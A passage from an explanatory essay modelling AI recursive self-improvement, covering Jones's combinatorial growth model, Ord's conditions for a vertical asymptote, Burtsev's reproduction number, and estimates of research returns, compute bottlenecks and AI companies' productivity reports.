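Jones's main example is an *exponential tail*, in which the share of designs that score above *x* is e^(−*θx*). If *θ* is 1, every extra point makes designs 2.7 times rarer. The best of *K* tested designs then scores about ln *K*. Doubling *K* therefore raises the best score by about ln 2, or 0.69, whether *K* rises from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million.

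With a fatter tail, high-scoring designs are less rare and further tests gain much more. The table shows the score that one design in *K* exceeds, which is roughly the best score to expect from *K* tests:

| Distribution of scores | *K* = 1,000 | *K* = 1 million | *K* = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
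| Lognormal | 22 | 116 | 403 |
| Pareto, with a share 1/*x*² above *x* | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 |

In the Pareto case, doubling the number of tests raises the best score by 41% instead of adding a fixed amount. The tail can also depend on the unit of measurement. If the logarithm of a program's speed has an exponential tail, the speed itself has a Pareto tail. Ord gives a similar example from chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly when measured by Elo rating but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

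New options help in this model only if the system tests them. If a system runs a million tests in a space with an exponential tail and *θ* = 1, its best design scores about 13.8. If new parts add a useless region that takes up half the tests, the best score falls by only 0.69, but the system takes twice as long to reach any given score. If the useless region takes up 999 of every 1,000 tests, the best score falls by half, to 6.9. But if designs in the new region become rarer only half as fast as the score rises (*θ* = 0.5), half a million tests there would find a design that scores about 26.

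Jones uses this result to argue that new ingredients can sustain exponential growth. If a recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2^*N* possible recipes. Each new ingredient doubles this number, which adds 0.69 to the best score if scores have an exponential tail. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity does too.

Jones's model requires people to learn the quality of every recipe. With 40 ingredients there are about a trillion recipes, and the next ingredient adds another trillion. In Jones's equations, the effort needed to evaluate a new ingredient depends on how many ingredients people have already evaluated, but not on how many recipes it makes possible. People testing recipes blindly, one at a time, would need twice as many tests for each new ingredient as for the one before. To keep adding ingredients at a steady rate, they would have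 to double their speed each time or learn which recipes to skip.

Jones cites the growing numbers of patents and academic publications as evidence for the combinatorial model. If scores have a thin tail, each new idea brings only a small improvement, so exponential growth needs more and more ideas, whereas a constant flow would be enough with a Pareto tail. Patent counts are fairly weak evidence about the tail because they also depend on patent law and how companies use it.

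### The time each round takes

In the Jones equation, when *β* is 0.25, each doubling of efficiency takes 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take 41 months, so a graph of efficiency would have a *vertical asymptote*, a date by which efficiency passes every finite level. Ord argues that growth can accelerate without a vertical asymptote.

If d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* × ln *A*, for instance, growth is faster than exponential, but *A* stays finite at every date. Ord suggests this could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number. A growth rate of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could also keep rising without *A* becoming infinite at any date.

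The Jones equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a real system improves in rounds. A finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, can't add up to infinity. Ord therefore proves that a system improving in rounds has a vertical asymptote if and only if

- infinitely many rounds take a finite total time, and
- their gains add up to infinity.

An asymptote requires the time per round to approach zero quickly enough that the total time is finite. Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on add up to an infinite time, so they rule out an asymptote however large the gains are. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total is finite, and even fairly small gains can produce an asymptote. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years,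 the second takes one, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

Ord doubts that the time per round can get arbitrarily close to zero. A better scaffold may take seconds to design, but a new pretraining method takes months and a new chip-making technology can take decades. The fast rounds change only a small part of the system, and Ord expects an agent that repeatedly redesigns the scaffold around an unchanged model to run out of improvements quickly. If the time per round reaches a minimum and each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, capability grows exponentially at a fast rate, then levels off as it nears its own limit.

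If more complex systems take longer to test, rounds could get longer instead. Ord mentions strain from a system's growing size or complexity as something that could stop its progress early, but doesn't model the effect on the length of a round. Suppose that every round doubles performance and the first takes a month:

| Time per round | Time for ten rounds | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every round | 2 months | Vertical asymptote |
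| Stays the same | 10 months | Exponential |
| Rises by a month every round | 55 months | Slower than exponential |
| Doubles every round | 85 years | Linear |

An improving system may also run its tests faster. Suppose the first round takes one month, and in each later round the testing work grows by 50% while the testing speed doubles. Each round then takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many rounds would take four months in total. So complexity slows the rounds down only if testing work grows faster than testing speed. Any step that the system can't speed up, such as a person's review of a change, sets a minimum time per round, so the system can't complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time.

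It would be hard to tell from early results which kind of growth a system was following. Whether there is an asymptote depends on what happens at every later level of capability, so faster growth over a limited period is only weak evidence for one.

### Gain, hardness and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of the feedback from the difficulty of further progress and the length of a development cycle. Capability is the logarithm of how much more cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of tasks. A *reproduction number*, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, then determines whether a small improvement leads to larger ones:

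**reproduction number = *χ* × *a* / *σ***

The *recursive gain*, *a*, is how strongly an increase in capability could raise the productivity of later research. Some of that gain may be lost in testing, training or deployment, and *χ* is the share that remains. *Frontier hardness*, *σ*, is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If the number calculated from these three quantities is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. If it is below 1, the effect fades.

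The Jones equation with AI labour is a special case of Burtsev's model with no delay. If we measure capability as the logarithm of *A*, then *λ* is the recursive gain and *β* is the hardness. If none of the gain is lost, the reproduction number is *λ*/*β*, which is above 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*. Burtsev's model also lets gain and hardness change as the system improves.

In the basic model, adding researchers or computing power speeds up progress but does not change the reproduction number. However much research takes place, the delay *τ* between an improvement and its effect on later research limits how fast that effect can grow. The maximum growth rate is the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by *τ*. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold per year. If larger systems take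 longer to test, *τ* rises and amplification slows, but the threshold for the reproduction number stays at 1.

Burtsev simulated a system that starts at a capability of 0 and has a limit of 1. The delay is six months, and the share of the gain that survives rises from half towards all of it. In every run, research gets harder as capability approaches the limit:

| Recursive gain (*a*) | Highest reproduction number | Years to reach 0.5 | Years to reach 0.8 |
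|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Feedback can save decades even when the reproduction number never reaches 1, as in the second row. With a gain of 3, the number rises only slightly above 1 and drops below it again before capability reaches 0.5, but the system keeps its lead. Nobody has measured the gains or the hardness directly, so Burtsev chose values for illustration, and the years are not forecasts.

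Improvements can also spread between organisations. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1. A tool that one laboratory adds to its design space may therefore help sustain acceleration elsewhere, even if it does too little to sustain acceleration in that laboratory alone.

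In this model, a new kind of architecture or training method can raise the limit on capability. Hardness is *h*/(*X* − *x*), where *x* is current capability, *X* is the limit and *h* sets how steeply research gets harder as *x* approaches *X*. In the simulations, *h* is 2 and *X* is 1, so at a capability of 0.5 the hardness is 4. If a breakthrough raises the limit to 2, hardness drops to 1.33 and the reproduction number triples. A system could go through several bursts of acceleration in this way, each ending as capability approaches the new limit.

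Burtsev also allows a breakthrough to change *h*. If the same breakthrough made the parts of the design much more interdependent and raised *h* from 2 to 8, hardness would rise to 5.33 and the reproduction number would fall by a quarter. The system would have more room to improve, but each step would add more difficulty to the next than it did before the breakthrough.

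## Is AI research getting harder faster than AI speeds it up?

In the Jones equation, once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. Economists usually estimate this ratio, which they call the returns to research effort. During steady growth, technology doubles *r* times each time research effort doubles.

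### Returns to research effort

The best-known estimates come from a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom and Charles Jones and two colleagues. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold in total, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, or almost thirtyfold. Their central estimate of *r* for the US economy was about 0.32, which implies that doubling productivity takes almost nine times as much research effort.

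Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed these data in *Estimating Idea Production*. They found that productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that 67 years of data are about as useful as three independent observations for telling *λ* and *β* apart. The data also can't rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find therefore rests partly on the assumption that research drives productivity.

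Erdil and colleagues also estimated *r* for five kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | roughly 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Every estimate except the one for chess uses a single average rate of improvement and a count of people who published papers in the field. The chess estimate uses 255 measurements of the program Stockfish and daily counts of the tests its developers ran, but it still depends heavily on the method. Simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing gives an *r* of 2.4, three times the estimate in the table.

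Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a new kind of component, a small neural network that judges positions. The statistical model treats such jumps as chance events, so the estimate can't show whether the network made later improvements easier or harder to find.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, put *r* for AI software at about 1 to 4. They set it higher than most of the figures in the table because those figures leave out improvements made after training, such as better scaffolds, and new abilities that don't count as efficiency. They lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where AI does the research but the supply of chips stays fixed.

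Values of *r* in that range lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes a month and AI researchers never duplicate one another's work. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and software improves 13-fold in a year. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and software improves without bound within three and a half months unless it reaches a limit first.

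They lower the range partly because past increases in computing power enlarged the design space. Each increase let researchers try algorithms that work only at larger scales, and some of these were easy to find. With fixed hardware, this supply of new algorithms would stop, so returns might diminish faster than they did historically.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though two of the three 90% ranges include values below 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at the estimated level once AI did all the research, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Their calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast (a *λ* of 1.40,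 above the usual limit of 1). With *λ* at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years.

Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly over the same period. Some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from that growth, in which case the estimates of *r* are too high.

### The dispute over computing power

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and its researchers design 100. If AI doubles the number of designs, the laboratory can run the more promising half and learn more from the same chips. But if nobody can tell which designs are promising without running them, the extra designs don't help.

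Economists describe such cases with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how each company's mix of staff and computing power changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. When they measured research computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so research labour could easily replace computing power. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. An elasticity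 of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Better algorithms wouldn't relieve the shortage in the second case, because they make the large models more powerful as well as the experiments used to predict those models' behaviour.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They based this on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption determines the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs in the second estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

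If the second estimate is right, progress on fixed hardware can accelerate only if *β* is below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. For that to happen, the options that new parts create would have to outweigh both the ideas already used up and the added interdependence. Whitfill and Wu find a negative *β* implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

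Small experiments may be a way round the bottleneck. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, Whitfill and Wu's analysis implies that predictions would have to keep getting better, because a fixed ability to extrapolate gives only a one-time increase in the number of experiments. Some algorithms also show their value only at large scales. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, brings large gains in large models but fairly small ones in small models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because their computing power was growing, and that an AI with fixed hardware might look for a different kind.

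### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a better model would have to help research for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale by a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Their condition is

**return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.**

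Each term is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. They estimate two of the terms:

- **Return to research: 1.** Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year. Algorithms are twice as efficient if they need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model.
- **Effect of efficiency on capability: 6.5.** Doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and the team assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

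Gaining one more point therefore takes algorithms about 15% more efficient (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). With a return of 1, maintaining the same percentage growth after that takes about 15% more research effort. Progress accelerates only if the extra point raises research productivity by more than that.

The 9% is a rough estimate of how much each point has helped. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, coding agents had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to meet the threshold.

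The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. The table shows what it would be at other published rates, if research inputs still tripled each year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
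| 6.3-fold | 1.7 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, which gives the 6.3-fold rate and puts the threshold at the current figure. Cunningham and colleagues point out that estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024 are also uncertain. If those estimates are too high, algorithms have improved faster than researchers think, and the threshold is lower. Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold. If inputs grew fivefold a year and algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would be about 23%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026, so inputs may well be growing faster than before.

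The 9% is at least as uncertain. The survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used to count the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would give 4% per point. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a similar staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

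A gain in staff productivity also raises total research effort by less than the gain itself, because research needs chips too. If staff account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises the total by about 59%, or 3% per point. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes how Anthropic converts staff productivity into overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed, or roughly fortyfold. The post's guess is that about fivefold would be enough.

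An average over 16 points can also mask a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The gain per point would have risen from 6% to 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, but nobody has measured it point by point.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that research has probably sped up much less. If half of the work isn't coding, and each piece of code needs its share of that other work, even instant coding can only double output. In the three-factor formula, faster coding mainly raises the number of trials and doesn't necessarily change the hit rate.

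Other tests give more direct evidence of how well AI searches. Anthropic compared models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research, and Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But when METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, they found inexpensive improvements at first and then levelled off after spending a few thousand dollars. Their returns diminished much faster than those of human contributors, although this result comes from a single run.

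Companies also report how much of the work AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Google reports that it uses AI, to differing degrees, in almost all coding, technical design and generation of research ideas. These figures don't show that progress has sped up. If AI adds research effort about as fast as research gets harder, capability can keep rising at the same rate even while AI does much of the work.

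Progress across the industry has sped up at least once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. A new kind of training may have opened up many easy improvements. But companies were also spending more on chips and staff, so the timing alone can't show that the new training caused the speedup.

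Individual models have since scored above the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's finding that its own models had improved 1.86 times as fast since Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast since Opus 4.6. So few models came after these that moving the starting point by one model more than doubles the estimate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts that a feedback loop caused the jump and lists other possible causes, including chance and an unusually large increase in training compute.

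In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test on real work tasks in which neither model met the organisation's standard for an employee. A one-point gain on the index may therefore help a research team less than the benchmarks suggest.

### Data that would isolate the design space

None of these figures isolates the effect of a larger design space. Estimates of *r* combine it with the effects of used-up ideas and interdependence, and productivity surveys can't separate the effect of new tools from that of better models.

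Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and AI research labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These data would narrow the estimates of *r* but would not separate its causes. A company could separate them by recording, for each change its researchers or agents try, whether it adjusts an existing part or adds a new one, its cost, the gain it brings and how many existing test results it alters. These records would give the number of trials, hit rate and average gain for each kind of change, and a measure of interdependence.

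Such records could still mislead, because researchers may add new components mainly when tuning has stopped working, as they did in Safdar and Saadeldin's experiment. A randomised comparison would avoid this problem. The company could copy an automated research project at several points and let half the copies add new components while the other half used only the existing ones. Every copy would get the same starting model, chips and time. Comparing their progress would show whether adding components helped at each point, and letting the copies run for many rounds would show whether any advantage lasted.
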